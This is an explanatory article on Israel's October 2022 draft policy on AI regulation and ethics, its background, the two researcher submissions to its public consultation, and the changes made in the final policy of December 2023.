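# Israel's October 2022 Draft Policy on AI Regulation and Ethics and Its Public Consultation

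## What was the draft, and why did Israel publish it in October 2022?

In a letter dated 30 October 2022, Orit Farkash-Hacohen, then Israel's minister of innovation, science and technology, presented a draft government policy on artificial intelligence (AI) and asked for public comment. AI here means computer systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions with some independence, such as software that reads X-rays, scores loan applicants or sorts job candidates. The ministry's draft is titled *מדיניות רגולציה ואתיקה בתחום הבינה המלאכותית בישראל* (2022), or "Policy on Regulation and Ethics in the Field of Artificial Intelligence in Israel", and official English texts call it the White Paper. Farkash-Hacohen proposed non-binding ethical principles, rules made field by field, and a government body to coordinate them, with no general AI law for the time being.

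She wrote that no Israeli government had previously presented principles for the use of AI to the public. In the notes to the draft, she justified doing so by saying that Israel had a leading high-tech industry but lagged well behind in government infrastructure and regulation for AI, partly because it had never had an orderly policy on the subject. She proposed "responsible innovation", which meant protecting people from the harms of AI while promoting the technology and the industry that makes it.

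### Decision 212 and the OECD principles

The draft carried out a government decision made fifteen months earlier. On 1 August 2021, *Government Resolution No. 212* (2021), usually known as Decision 212, made the innovation minister responsible for civilian AI policy and required the minister to draw up a national plan. The decision covered regulation, data policy, ethics, international cooperation and the use of AI in the civilian public sector. A team from several ministries had 180 days to submit recommendations, which meant late January 2022 if counted from the decision. The innovation ministry's director general headed the team, and its members included the Prime Minister's Office, the defence and finance ministries and the Innovation Authority, the state agency for technological innovation.

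In this part of Decision 212, the government set aside up to NIS 550 million for 2021–2023, mostly to train researchers, establish a national supercomputing centre and improve computer processing of Hebrew and Arabic. The same list included "creation of a regulatory environment that allows for the development of the fields", which the innovation ministry was to lead. Regulation was one part of a programme to grow an industry, which probably explains some of the draft's caution about new law.

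The government also told the minister to take account of legal and ethical principles accepted in the world, and it named one example: the AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in 2019. There are five of them:

- AI should contribute to sustainable development and well-being.
- It should respect human-centred values and fairness.
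- Its use and workings should be transparent.
- Systems should be robust and safe.
- Someone should be accountable for the results.

A second part of the OECD text advises governments on matters such as research funding and training. The text is not binding, but the Israeli drafters valued it because the United States, Japan and the OECD's European members had agreed on it despite their different approaches to regulation. They also cited the precedent of the OECD's 1980 privacy principles, which were also non-binding but became a basis for privacy legislation. Israel, an OECD member, had taken part in the discussions on the wording of the AI principles.

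The OECD principles leave the choice of instrument to each country, which can pursue all five with a new statute, official guidance, or existing laws.

### Earlier Israeli work

Israeli experts had been working on that choice since 2018, when the prime minister launched the National Initiative for Secured Intelligent Systems. Ben-Israel and Matania chaired the initiative and Friedman coordinated it. Their *Harnessing Innovation* (2020) describes how hundreds of volunteers from universities, industry and government divided into 15 working groups. Karine Nahon led the group on ethics and regulation, which reported in November 2019. It wanted a standing mechanism inside government to give regulators one clear and consistent policy. It also recommended looking at controlled regulatory environments, which are close to what are now called regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a regulator relaxes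 some rules so that a company can test a new product under supervision. Both ideas reappear in the 2022 draft, which contains a coordination centre and sandboxes.

Ben-Israel and colleagues argued for "balanced regulation" and described a tool for matching the type of regulation to the risk of the activity. Under this risk-based approach, a film recommender and a system for diagnosing cancer would face different rules. They wrote in a personal capacity, not on behalf of the government.

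The initiative's main report, published in September 2020, recommended spending NIS 10 billion over five years and placing a dedicated administration in the Prime Minister's Office. The State Comptroller of Israel's 2024 audit of the country's preparations for AI, *ההיערכות הלאומית בתחום הבינה המלאכותית*, found that the recommendations never reached the government or any other forum with the power to decide on them.

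A second report had slightly more success. It came from a committee under Orna Berry, appointed in February 2020 by the chair of the TELEM forum, a voluntary framework through which public bodies, including the finance ministry, the defence ministry's research directorate and the Innovation Authority, jointly fund research infrastructure. The committee reported that December. It asked for NIS 5.26 billion, according to the Israel Tech Policy Institute's primer *Israel's New AI Policy*, and recommended regulation that would enable and encourage AI. The NIS 550 million in Decision 212 was the plan's first instalment, about a tenth of the amount requested.

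Two narrower exercises were more directly relevant to the draft. In June 2021 the Innovation Authority and the economic law department of the Ministry of Justice invited the public to report regulatory barriers to AI, with an emphasis on trials of new technology. The following year, before it co-wrote the draft, the department received a study of AI in financial services from researchers at Tel Aviv University. They advised the government to adopt consistent rules across financial services, separate from those for other industries.

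The innovation ministry launched its national AI programme on 18 July 2022, under the mandate of Decision 212. Hayadan, an Israeli science news site, reported that officials from ministries and regulators attended the launch, along with senior figures from Mobileye, Microsoft and Google. As late as June 2023, Goldschmidt (2023), in *בינה מלאכותית יוצרת*, a briefing on generative AI from the research centre of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, could find neither a full published version of the programme nor a clear total budget. This does not quite fit with the account of the State Comptroller of Israel, who dates the programme's publication to January 2023. The Comptroller called the programme a "dead letter" that nobody carried out after the government changed. Benson (2026), in *Israel Approves National AI Plan to Strengthen Technological Self-Reliance*, reported that on 16 June 2026 the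 government approved a national AI plan that the Prime Minister's Office had drawn up.

### Two foreign models

By the autumn of 2022 the drafters could compare two worked-out answers from abroad. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and legislators were still negotiating over it. The Act is horizontal legislation, meaning one law that covers AI in every part of the economy. The Commission sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk:

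| Level of risk | What the Commission proposed in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable | A ban |
| High | Entry in an EU-wide register, a check before the system goes on the market, and duties on risk management, testing, data, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity |
| Limited | Duties of transparency |
| Low or minimal | No duties |

People often call bans of the first kind red lines, because no safeguard makes the use lawful. One example in Goldschmidt's outline of the bill is social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or status.

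The British government took the opposite approach. In July 2022, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, which proposed sectoral regulation, in which each field's regulator makes the rules for AI used in that field. The government would write six general principles on safety, security, transparency, fairness, responsibility and redress, and each regulator would decide what they required in its field, such as what fairness required of an insurer or an employer. The principles would have no statutory force at first, and regulators would begin with guidance and voluntary measures. These are forms of soft regulation, a term for tools that lack legal force or that companies adopt by choice, including ethical principles, technical standards and self-regulation.

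Britain objected to the European design on practical grounds. The department thought a fixed central list of risks would treat similar-looking systems alike even where the context made one far more dangerous than the other. Such a list would also go out of date and make poor use of what regulators know about their own fields. The department acknowledged that under its own design, rules would be less uniform and regulators' remits could overlap. It also acknowledged that the data protection regulator could fine companies while the equality regulator could not, and that some regulators lacked the skills to deal with AI. The department did not rule out legislation later.

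A sectoral rule can be as binding as any other law, although the British paper combined "sectoral" with "soft" regulation. In March 2022, for example, the Knesset amended the Traffic Ordinance to allow trials of driverless vehicles on public roads. Anyone who wants to run a trial needs a permit and must meet binding safety and cybersecurity requirements.

The Israeli drafters summarised both models and also covered American guidance from 2020, which told federal agencies to avoid needless barriers to AI, and the plans for an AI treaty at the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation. Their position was close to the British one. Israeli experts had recommended a coordinating mechanism and rules fitted to risk well before July 2022, so the similarity does not show that the drafters took their position from Britain.

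### Authors and structure

Officials at the innovation ministry and the economic law department of the Ministry of Justice wrote the draft. Tom Dan, the innovation ministry's deputy director general, and Yosef Gedalyahu, a lawyer in the economic law department, coordinated the work. Amit Ashkenazi, a former legal adviser to the National Cyber Directorate, was central to writing it.

The document opens with the minister's letter. Three pages of principles follow, then four pages of explanatory notes, and Farkash-Hacohen signed these herself. Her wording was that she "intended" to adopt the principles, so they were still proposals. Behind them comes a professional annex of about 100 pages, with a summary and six parts:

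1. background on AI and on the need for a policy;
2. the state of Israeli law;
3. the work of international organisations and other countries;
4. the problems that AI raises, from discrimination and unexplained decisions to privacy;
5. possible ways of dealing with each problem;
6. the recommended policy.

The second part, which matters most to the choice of instrument, goes through Israeli law field by field. The drafters argued that much of it already applies to AI. If a system causes damage, a court can ask whether the builder owed a duty of care and could have foreseen the harm, as in any negligence case. The privacy law of 1981 applies to personal data that a company uses to train a model. If software concludes a contract on its own, a court could attribute the intention to the company that runs it. The drafters were less sure of this point, because a committee on electronic commerce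 had once discussed it and the committee's rule never made it into a bill. They concluded that existing law gives some answer to some of the problems, and that regulators or legislators may have to fill gaps. The more that existing law covers, the weaker the case for a separate AI statute, so the recommendation depends on this part of the annex.

The draft covered only the private sector and left public bodies' use of AI to separate work under the Ministry of Justice.

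### The date and the election

The official English summary of the final December 2023 policy dates the draft to 17 November 2022, eighteen days after the date on the minister's letter. No published explanation for the difference has been found. The earlier date is better supported, since it appears on both the letter and the statement of principles, and Goldschmidt also places publication in October.

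The minister said she wanted a text that autumn so that she could present it at the next meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that Israel had only recently joined. She may also have wanted the draft out before the general election of 1 November 2022, since her letter is dated two days earlier, but she did not mention the election in it. She also expected the policy to help Israel's standing in international AI rankings, but the State Comptroller of Israel found that the country fell from 20th place in 2020 to 30th in 2023 in the Oxford index of government readiness for AI.

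The new government, Israel's 37th, took office at the end of December, and the innovation ministry passed to another minister while the draft was still a proposal. On 24 February 2023 the new cabinet adopted a follow-up to Decision 212, the Government of Israel's *Reinforcement of the technological leadership of the State of Israel* (2023). The follow-up provided up to NIS 500 million more for AI. According to the Israel Tech Policy Institute, it also instructed the ministry to establish a "government knowledge and coordination center in the field of AI", which Farkash-Hacohen had proposed four months earlier.

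## What did respondents to the consultation argue?

In the letter to which Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology attached the draft, Farkash-Hacohen invited the public to comment and specifically mentioned academia, industry and civil society organisations. The letter sets no deadline, and no other source found gives one or the number of comments received. Two formal submissions were found, both from researchers.

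Shwartz Altshuler, Cahane and colleagues (2022) sent the first submission, *חוות דעת בעניין מסמך עקרונות מדיניות, רגולציה ואתיקה בתחום הבינה המלאכותית* ("Opinion on the Principles of Policy, Regulation and Ethics in AI"), on 24 December 2022, eight weeks after the date on the minister's letter. The four signatories came from the Israel Democracy Institute (a research institute in Jerusalem), the Hebrew University's Federmann Cyber Security Research Center, and McMaster University in Canada. Elad Gil and Tal Mimran signed the second submission, which the Tachlith Institute, an Israeli policy research body, made jointly with the Federmann Center. Its English version is undated, but Gil and Mimran expected the US Supreme Court to hear *Gonzalez v. Google* soon, which it did in February 2023.

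Amir Cahane, who signed the first opinion, also published his own commentary. The three texts therefore come from a small, overlapping group, so any agreement among them is weak evidence of wider opinion.

No submission has been found from an industry body, a technology company, the Israel Internet Association, a civil rights group or a university acting in its own name. Companies did take part in the discussion, including at an event on the draft, *Policy, Regulation and Ethics* (2022), which Tel Aviv University held on 27 December with representatives of government, industry and academia. *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence*, the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology's English text of the final policy, reports extensive consultation with the private sector and civil society. Neither source records what the companies wanted. The published arguments come from people who wanted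 firmer rules, and the ministry may have heard very different ones in private.

The Israel Democracy Institute opinion was also the source of all three criticisms of the draft in Goldschmidt's June 2023 written briefing to the Knesset's science and technology committee. The criticisms were that other countries were not relying on soft regulation alone, that the draft ignored AI in the public sector, and that it treated AI separately from privacy and cybersecurity, where Israeli regulation had already failed.

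### Binding law or voluntary rules

None of these respondents asked for an AI law straight away. Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues thought AI regulation should in principle rest on legislation, and that the draft should have prepared for it. In January 2023, a group that included two of the four repeated much of this argument in a letter to the Health Ministry about separate guidelines for medical machine learning, and added that they were not calling for immediate legislation. Cahane agreed with the drafters that it was too early for an Israeli AI act. The drafters had recommended that regulators run trials and that Israel take part in international rule-making, and he faulted them for not directing this work towards such an act.

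The drafters wanted regulators to gain experience first and left open whether to pass a general law later. Their critics wanted the government to announce that legislation was coming and use that time to draft it. Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues warned that market forces and court rulings would otherwise settle the rules, and not necessarily well.

They objected to voluntary rules because companies' incentives to follow them vary. A company has commercial reasons to follow a principle of reliability and safety, because customers want products that work, but it may also have commercial reasons to ignore a principle against discrimination, as a lender with an opaque scoring model might. Reputation also matters more to some firms than to others. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon stopped or suspended sales of facial recognition to police in 2020, but Clearview AI, a young company built on that technology,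 kept selling it. By 2021 police in at least 24 countries had used its product. The four researchers also feared "ethics washing", in which an industry encourages lofty discussion of ethics to delay effective regulation.

The argument about incentives is convincing, but the draft left less to goodwill than the argument implies. Existing discrimination law still applied to decisions companies made through software, and sectoral regulators could make binding rules. The more serious weakness is that discrimination would be hard to detect. A rejected borrower who cannot find out how a model reached its decision will struggle to prove discrimination, and a voluntary principle does not force the lender to explain.

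Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues also argued that the draft's support for regulatory sandboxes was in tension with its lack of binding rules on AI. Companies enter a sandbox to be exempt from rules that would otherwise bind them, so without binding rules on AI they have less reason to enter one. This argument holds for duties specific to AI, but less so for medicine, finance or transport, where regulators already have many rules they could relax.

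### Red lines and the public sector

The draft listed no banned uses. Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues wrote that a government might ban a use if it harmed basic rights too seriously or if the technology was too immature. Their example of immature technology was software said to recognise emotions, which the British Information Commissioner had warned about in October 2022. Such a ban could end once the evidence improved.

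This is a good answer to the drafters' main reason for holding off on legislation, which was uncertainty about AI. That uncertainty can also be a reason to hold off on using AI where it could do grave damage.

The four researchers pointed to bans, or proposals for bans, in very different legal systems. Besides the EU's proposal, they cited a 2021 bill in the US Congress to stop federal bodies from using biometric systems without explicit legal authority, and Chinese rules against recommendation algorithms that encourage addiction, especially among minors. Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, had called for a moratorium on AI that endangers human rights. The European and American texts were still proposals, so these examples are better evidence of where debate was heading than of settled practice.

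At a minimum, they wanted Israel to adopt the bans in the EU proposal. They singled out the bans on real-time biometric identification for law enforcement and on social scoring by public authorities or on their behalf. They would allow exceptions only for national security, and only where the security agencies' actions were necessary and proportionate.

Both bans restrict the state, so the ministry could have replied that they belonged to the separate work on public bodies. Cahane answered this objection in his commentary by arguing that private companies may develop such systems and public authorities may deploy them later. Even so, much of the case for these red lines depends on extending the policy to the public sector.

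The researchers made that case too in their opinion. They argued that public bodies already used learning systems, and that the technology could affect people's welfare benefits, taxes and treatment by the police. Purchasing also links the public and private sectors. When the state sets a technical standard in a tender, suppliers have a reason to build it into the products they sell to everyone else, and government offices also use products made for private customers. The researchers expected separate policies for the two sectors to produce duplication and contradictions.

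The point about purchasing is the most useful of these, because a ministry can put conditions in a tender without waiting for an AI law. Cahane was milder about the omission. He thought the draft's focus on private companies might explain its caution, and he would have expected a firmer approach to the government's own systems.

### The "backyard" argument

Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues warned that Israel could become a technological "backyard" where companies carry on practices that Europe bans and Israel does not. They conceded that lower standards might well encourage innovation, but said it would not necessarily be the kind that Israel should want.

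The drafters had partly anticipated this worry, since they wanted Israeli rules to match those of developed countries as far as possible. The four researchers replied that exporters have to meet foreign standards anyway, and that the people at risk are Israelis subject to systems built for the home market. They noted that in 2022 the Privacy Protection Authority had considered special duties for Israeli databases holding information from the EU, to satisfy European requirements, which would have left Israelis' own data with weaker protection.

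They also cited a 2022 study by Yom-Tov and Ofran that linked data protection laws in the EU and California to a shift of clinical trials to countries with fewer protections. That link does not prove that the laws caused the shift, and AI companies may behave differently from drug companies.

They also recalled the binary options industry, which sold speculative financial products from Israel to investors overseas until the Knesset criminalized it. That episode supports the case for binding law, but the Knesset acted through the Securities Law, which covers a single field, so it is also compatible with the draft's sectoral approach.

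Gil and Mimran of the Tachlith Institute expected businesses from well-prepared countries to enter the European market more easily, because the EU proposal would place duties on manufacturers, importers, distributors and users of high-risk systems. They wanted Israel to avoid repeating what they called the compliance crisis in privacy law. They also noted that Council of Europe negotiators were paying special attention to vulnerable groups such as minors, while the Israeli drafters had not.

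### Existing law and the choice of ministry

Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues objected to a "bubble" of AI regulation, cut off from the law on privacy, cybersecurity, competition and election advertising. This criticism is unfair to the draft, whose annex reviews Israeli law at length. Their better point was that Israel had neglected its privacy and cybersecurity law, and that AI policy built on it would inherit the defects. They also worried about broad security exemptions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the state had used counter-terrorism tracking tools for a civilian purpose, and they feared that AI systems could move from security to civilian use in the same way.

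They wanted the government to begin updating four areas of law at once:

- copyright
- privacy
- evidence
- government procurement

The open question in copyright was who owns a work generated by AI. The picture agency Getty Images had already banned such images in September 2022 for fear of legal challenges. On procurement, the respondents were concerned about the data that software collects when government offices use it, and cited the Health Ministry's chatbot during the pandemic. They gave no example for the law of evidence. The Ministry of Justice would run the process and set a timetable.

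The drafters had also accepted that legislators might need to fill gaps, but they left regulators to look for them. The four researchers argued that this was too slow because companies were already selling text and image generators, biometric identification and medical aids. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT supported their argument. It came on 30 November 2022, a month after the minister's letter and about three weeks before the opinion.

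They also asked for a way to examine risk at each stage of a product's life, from collecting data through training to installation at a customer's site. For example, they asked whether an Israeli company should be allowed to use a model trained on data that China gathered for social scoring, and compared this to whether an Israeli criminal court may use intelligence that another country obtained by torture. The drafters had proposed a common risk-management tool but had not yet designed it, so officials could have taken up this suggestion without changing the policy.

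The opinion argued that the Ministry of Justice should lead on framework legislation, because the innovation ministry exists to promote industry. The Ministry of Justice's economic law department had already co-written the draft and would assist the coordination centre, so the complaint was about which ministry would lead. The innovation ministry's mandate came from Decision 212, so giving the lead to the Ministry of Justice would probably have needed a new government decision.

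This stemmed from a disagreement about the aim of regulation. Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues thought that the drafters, in balancing protection against innovation, left out the benefits of protection, since entrepreneurs know from clear limits what they can safely build. Gil and Mimran took a similar view. The claim is plausible, but neither submission supports it with figures on investment or new companies.

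### Holding the regulators together

Both submissions pointed out that sectoral regulators may impose conflicting rules on the same technology, and that some uses fall outside every regulator's field. The respondents proposed different remedies.

Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues wanted both horizontal and sectoral rules. A horizontal law could require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, to label AI-generated text and images, and to respect the red lines. Sectoral rules would deal with problems that specialists understand better. New York City, for instance, requires independent bias audits of software used in hiring and promotion, and Illinois requires employers to tell applicants when AI assesses their video interviews. The opinion does not detail which duties belong in the horizontal law and which should be left to regulators.

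The Tachlith Institute accepted the draft's decision not to propose a general AI law. Gil and Mimran called it "a rational and understandable choice" and thought that economy-wide regulation would significantly harm local industry. They were much less happy with the draft's alternative, which they described as a menu of tools for each regulator to choose from. They were especially worried about general-purpose AI, which people can use for many different tasks, because no single regulator is responsible for it. They doubted that the proposed coordination centre, which could advise but had no binding powers, could impose a common policy.

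As a remedy, Gil and Mimran proposed a national regulator, a "regulator of regulators". It would set binding policy for uses of AI that cross sectors and issue guidelines on how to interpret existing law. People who believed a sectoral regulator's decision had harmed them could ask the national regulator to re-examine the policy behind it. Gil and Mimran saw this as a middle way between one general law and separate sectoral regimes.

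A body with binding authority over regulators that have their own statutory powers would almost certainly need a statute, a difficulty the plan's proponents did not address. Israel could therefore avoid a general law on AI and still have to pass one on who governs it. Their model was a 2018 draft law on the National Cyber Directorate, which Cahane described as still pending when he wrote about the AI draft. The Israel Democracy Institute group, meanwhile, treated cybersecurity as an example of regulatory failure.

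A central body that can overrule a health or banking regulator may also know less than that regulator about hospitals or banks. Gil and Mimran wanted to leave sectoral regulators some flexibility, but did not say how much. The drafters, by contrast, relied on advice, a regulators' forum and a shared risk tool, and had no evident way to settle disputes between regulators.

### A common method for legal uncertainty

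The Tachlith Institute also wanted every regulator and government lawyer to approach new problems in the same way, under the guidance of the Ministry of Justice's legal counsel and legislative affairs department. Gil and Mimran recommended a method that the legal scholars Crootof and Ard published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in 2021. The method starts by identifying exactly what has become uncertain, rather than assuming that new technology always needs new law.

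Gil and Mimran's example was a clinic that installs a machine to analyse patients' scans and data. The method has three stages:

1. **Classify the uncertainty.** Application uncertainty is about whether existing rules on medical devices cover the machine at all. Normative uncertainty is about whether applying those rules would serve their purpose. Institutional uncertainty is about whether bodies such as the Health Ministry and the Privacy Protection Authority have the competence and legal power to answer the other two questions.
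2. **Choose an initial response.** Regulators usually allow the technology under existing rules while they learn more. If the known risk is serious, they may restrict or ban it from the start.
3. **Settle the law.** Legislators, regulators or courts can extend existing law to the technology, develop new rules, or create a new regulatory regime.

Gil and Mimran took the example only as far as the first stage, but it could continue. The Health Ministry might let clinics use the machine as long as a doctor checks every result, and collect data on its errors. The ministry could then extend the existing device rules if they worked well, or it might need new ones if the machine kept changing after approval in ways those rules weren't written to handle.

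Crootof and Ard's method would have added to the draft by helping regulators identify what is wrong with the law. The proposed risk-management tool would help them judge how dangerous a use is, but a low-risk product can still raise a difficult legal question, and a dangerous one may already fall under good rules. But a shared method cannot guarantee the uniformity that Gil and Mimran wanted, because two regulators could classify a problem identically and still disagree at the second stage about how much risk to tolerate.

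### Early rules on accountability

Gil and Mimran supported soft regulation on the whole. They would depart from it if the use of AI has an immediate and significant effect on human rights and there is reason to fear that later regulation would come too late. They quoted a dilemma usually credited to David Collingridge. Nobody can foresee a technology's social consequences early on, and by the time they are clear, the technology is so embedded that it is very hard to control.

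The Tachlith Institute used the filtering of content on social media as its test case. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gave platforms broad immunity for what users posted and left them free to remove material. The platforms then built algorithms that do much of the filtering and so influence what billions of people can say and see. The institute argued that this led to both the spread of harmful content and excessive censorship without due process.

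Governments began to respond only once the industry was large and powerful. Texas barred large platforms from removing posts for their political views, and the EU's Digital Services Act required platforms to publish information about their removal policies. The US Supreme Court had a chance to narrow the immunity in *Gonzalez v. Google*, but it decided the case in May 2023 without ruling on the question. That outcome fits the warning that late correction can be hard.

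But the dilemma also supports the drafters. They avoided a general law on the grounds that nobody can foresee the consequences early on, which is the dilemma's first half. Gil and Mimran's two conditions are a sensible way to decide when the second half should prevail, but the pair did not specify what an accountability rule would require of a company.

A difference in liability law also weakens the comparison with social media. A special statute shielded American platforms from liability, while the Israeli drafters proposed no immunity for AI companies. Gil and Mimran's own Israeli examples show courts applying existing law to search engines. In *Savir v. Bar Noy*, the court held that a search engine must act to remove an erroneous result when the person responsible refuses to cooperate, and a later ruling pointed towards a limited duty for Google to take down material after a complaint.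 These rulings took litigation and years of delay, but the judges did not need a new statute.

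## What changed in the final policy of December 2023?

Ofir Akunis, the innovation minister in the new government, endorsed the final policy on 13 December 2023, according to *Proactive caution*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The ministry announced it four days later, according to the Israel Tech Policy Institute, more than thirteen months after Farkash-Hacohen's letter. The law firm AYR told clients that week, in *A final version has been published of the Israeli Government's document* (2023), that the final text adopted the draft's principles "with concrete and important additions". Most of the additions are modest, and some of what looks new was already in the draft.

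The full policy is in Hebrew. The English version, *Responsible Innovation* (Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology, 2023), is a short summary that focuses on the recommendations, whereas the draft came with a long annex. A point missing from the English version may therefore still be in the Hebrew.

Two of the draft's points that are missing from the English summary appear in other accounts of the policy. The drafters wrote that AI systems should not pose an unreasonable safety risk. Those words appear in the ministry's own announcement, which the Israeli science site Hayadan published in translation as *Israel adopts international principles for innovation and responsible use of artificial intelligence*. The drafters also wanted technologically neutral rules, meaning rules that do not fit only one kind of system. Ravia and Hammer (2023), in *Israel Publishes AI Regulatory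 Policy Document*, count this as part of the policy.

### What stayed the same

The final policy makes the same seven recommendations that ended the draft's annex, with the order of two swapped. The ministry again recommended a regulatory policy, a set of ethical principles, a coordination centre, a survey of how regulated companies use AI, two consultation forums, participation in international rule-making and a risk-management tool. It also kept the draft's list of seven problems: discrimination, human oversight, explainability, disclosure, safety, accountability and privacy.

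The regulatory policy still has six components:

- each sector's regulator decides whether its field needs rules on AI;
- Israeli rules match those of leading countries and international organisations as far as possible;
- the strictness of a rule depends on the risk;
- rules develop in steps, with pilots and regulatory sandboxes;
- regulators prefer soft regulation where they can;
- industry, academia, civil society and the public take part.

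The final policy also still has six ethical principles, which the ministry adapted from the OECD's. They cover growth and Israeli leadership in innovation, respect for people and their rights, equality, transparency, safety, and accountability. The Israel Tech Policy Institute pointed out that the first is more of a goal than an ethical principle. The principles are not binding, and the ministry repeated the drafters' statement that they are not a tool for interpreting the law.

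### What is new

| Subject | Draft, October 2022 | Final policy, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| General AI law | None at this stage, though the position may change | None for now, with a periodic review of whether Israel needs one |
| Transparency | Consider telling people about AI that they deal with or that affects them, and explaining its decisions | The same three items, listed separately, with intellectual property as a new limit |
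| Equality | Consider equality, diversity and the risk of discrimination | Consider bias and discrimination, and also AI's potential to promote equality |
| Coordination centre | Advises, shares knowledge and runs forums | Also monitors implementation and leads Israel's representation abroad; has a steering committee; needs a "sufficient" budget |
| Survey of AI uses | Regulators carry it out | Regulators take "immediate measures" to carry it out |
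| Risk-management tool | A team set up by the ministry's director general develops it | The coordination centre leads the work |
| Foundation models | No separate recommendation | Future work |
| Public sector | Separate work | Separate work |

The periodic review was only partly new. Farkash-Hacohen had already written that the position on legislation might change as the technology matured, and the drafters wanted the regulators' forum to discuss regularly whether the policy needed updating. In the final version, Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology applied the review specifically to horizontal legislation, which it said Israel might one day need because some problems recur across sectors. The drafters had used those shared problems to argue for coordination. The ministry set no interval for the review and no test for when a law would become necessary. According to its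 announcement, as Hayadan published it, the centre's steering committee would examine from time to time whether the policy should change.

The three items under transparency are mostly a tidier version of the draft. People should know that they are dealing with an AI system, know when one helps make a decision about them, and receive an explanation they can understand, in each case "to the extent possible and in appropriate cases". The limit for intellectual property is a more substantial change. A lender could cite it when refusing to explain a rejected loan, arguing that an explanation would reveal how its scoring model works. The principle is not binding, so the limit would matter only once a regulator turned the principle into a rule, but the regulator would be starting from a text that already favours the lender on this point.

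The coordination centre changed most. In the draft, it was mainly meant to provide advice and information. In the final policy, the ministry also wanted it to reduce overlaps between regulators, lead work that crosses sectors, and monitor whether the government carries out the policy. A senior official of the innovation ministry would chair the steering committee, which would also include the justice and finance ministries and the state's regulation, privacy, digital and innovation agencies.

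Having the finance ministry on the committee could help the centre get funding, though the ministry did not say how much the centre would need. The centre still cannot overrule a regulator. If the banking and insurance regulators take opposite views of the same scoring model, the centre can only bring them together and advise them.

The English wording also leaves some doubt about which ministry would house the centre. The innovation ministry proposed it "in collaboration with" the economic law department "at the Ministry of Justice", which could be read as placing the centre in the Ministry of Justice. The announcement is clearer that the innovation ministry would establish the centre with the department's help, much as in the draft.

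The other clear addition is foundation models. Elkin-Koren and Perel, legal scholars who cite the Hebrew policy, explain that these models learn from enormous and varied data and can handle a very wide range of tasks. Older systems learned from limited data for one purpose, such as identifying people who pose a financial risk. The ministry promised only to study the implications of foundation models and "Frontier AI", a term for the most capable models. Until it does, regulators have no guidance on a chatbot that gives both medical and financial advice.

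Like the draft, the final policy leaves the public sector to separate work. The ministry conceded, however, that parts of the policy could apply to public bodies without changes.

### How the respondents' demands fared

The final policy did not fully meet any of the main demands in the two published submissions, one from the Israel Democracy Institute (IDI) group and the other from the Tachlith Institute with the Federmann Center.

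| Demand | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Announce a general AI law and start drafting it | IDI group | Partly met: a periodic review, with no commitment to legislate |
| Ban some uses outright | IDI group | Not met |
| Cover the public sector | IDI group | Not met |
| Update the law on copyright, privacy, evidence and procurement | IDI group | Not met |
| Let the Ministry of Justice lead | IDI group | Not met: it remains a partner |
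| Examine risk throughout a product's life | IDI group | Partly met, but the draft already included this in general terms |
| Make companies disclose and label AI by law | IDI group | Not met: disclosure remains a voluntary principle, and labelling is absent |
| Create a national regulator with binding powers | Tachlith | Not met: the centre is larger but still advisory |
| Give all regulators one method for legal uncertainty | Tachlith | Not met: the shared tool deals only with risk |
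| Set accountability rules where AI affects basic rights | Tachlith | Not met |
| Deal with general-purpose AI | Tachlith | Partly met: future work |
| Take account of vulnerable groups | Tachlith | Partly met: one mention |

These results are based on the English summary, and the Hebrew text may go further on small points. It is unlikely to contain red lines, however, because the ministry would hardly have left a list of bans out of its own summary.

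The ministry said little about vulnerable groups in the final policy. It noted that people may not know when a company is using AI in their case, especially vulnerable groups and people with weak digital skills. It made no recommendation on this point and did not mention minors, whom Gil and Mimran had singled out in the Tachlith Institute submission.

The periodic review is the closest Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues came to success, but every review could end with the conclusion that it is still too early for the law they wanted.

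### What else could explain the changes

Changes in the final policy that match a demand may have had another cause. In the English text, the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology stated that the draft "formed the basis for public consultations", but it did not describe any comments or explain why it accepted or rejected them. No published reply to the two submissions has been found.

International events could also explain the promise to study foundation models. ChatGPT came out a month after the draft, and by the following summer Israeli politicians would have heard about this kind of AI from many sources. In June 2023, Goldschmidt briefed the Knesset on generative AI and cited an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, a public statement on the risks of AI, and an AI company chief's testimony to the US Congress. Britain held the first global AI Safety Summit in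 November 2023, according to the law firm White & Case. The summit's term was "frontier AI", whereas Gil and Mimran had written about "general-purpose" systems. The ministry's wording therefore fits international events slightly better than it fits the submission, although officials could easily have had both in mind.

The coordination centre probably grew mostly because of Decision 173, the February 2023 follow-up to Decision 212. Once the cabinet had ordered a centre, officials had to work out what it would do and who would oversee it. In its December announcement, the ministry cited Decision 173 as the basis for the centre. Both submissions had also criticised weak coordination, which may have contributed. But Gil and Mimran most wanted binding authority, and the ministry did not propose any.

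The Ministry of Justice's opinion on copyright explains less. The ministry's English text links to a file of the opinion dated 18 December 2022, six days before the IDI group sent its submission, so the opinion cannot have been a response to it. The IDI group had also asked who owns what a model produces, while the opinion, according to *Israel*, a guide for lawyers (Zaltsman, Lestrel and Itzhaki, 2024), concluded that developers may generally train models on other people's works.

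The opinion also does not account for the new limit on transparency, which protects the secrets of the company that runs the system. The ministry wrote that developers had "legitimate concerns" about explaining their systems while protecting their intellectual property. Companies make this kind of argument, and the ministry says it consulted them, so the argument may well have come from industry, but no published industry submission confirms this. Officials could also have reached it on their own, since the drafters had already noted that technology companies rely on trade secrets.

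The change of minister seems to matter least, because so little of the substance changed. Akunis said he was adopting the conclusions of "comprehensive and professional staff work", which the same two ministries had done under his predecessor, Farkash-Hacohen. He went further than she had in one respect, by promising to seek a government decision that would adopt the policy and direct regulators to follow it.

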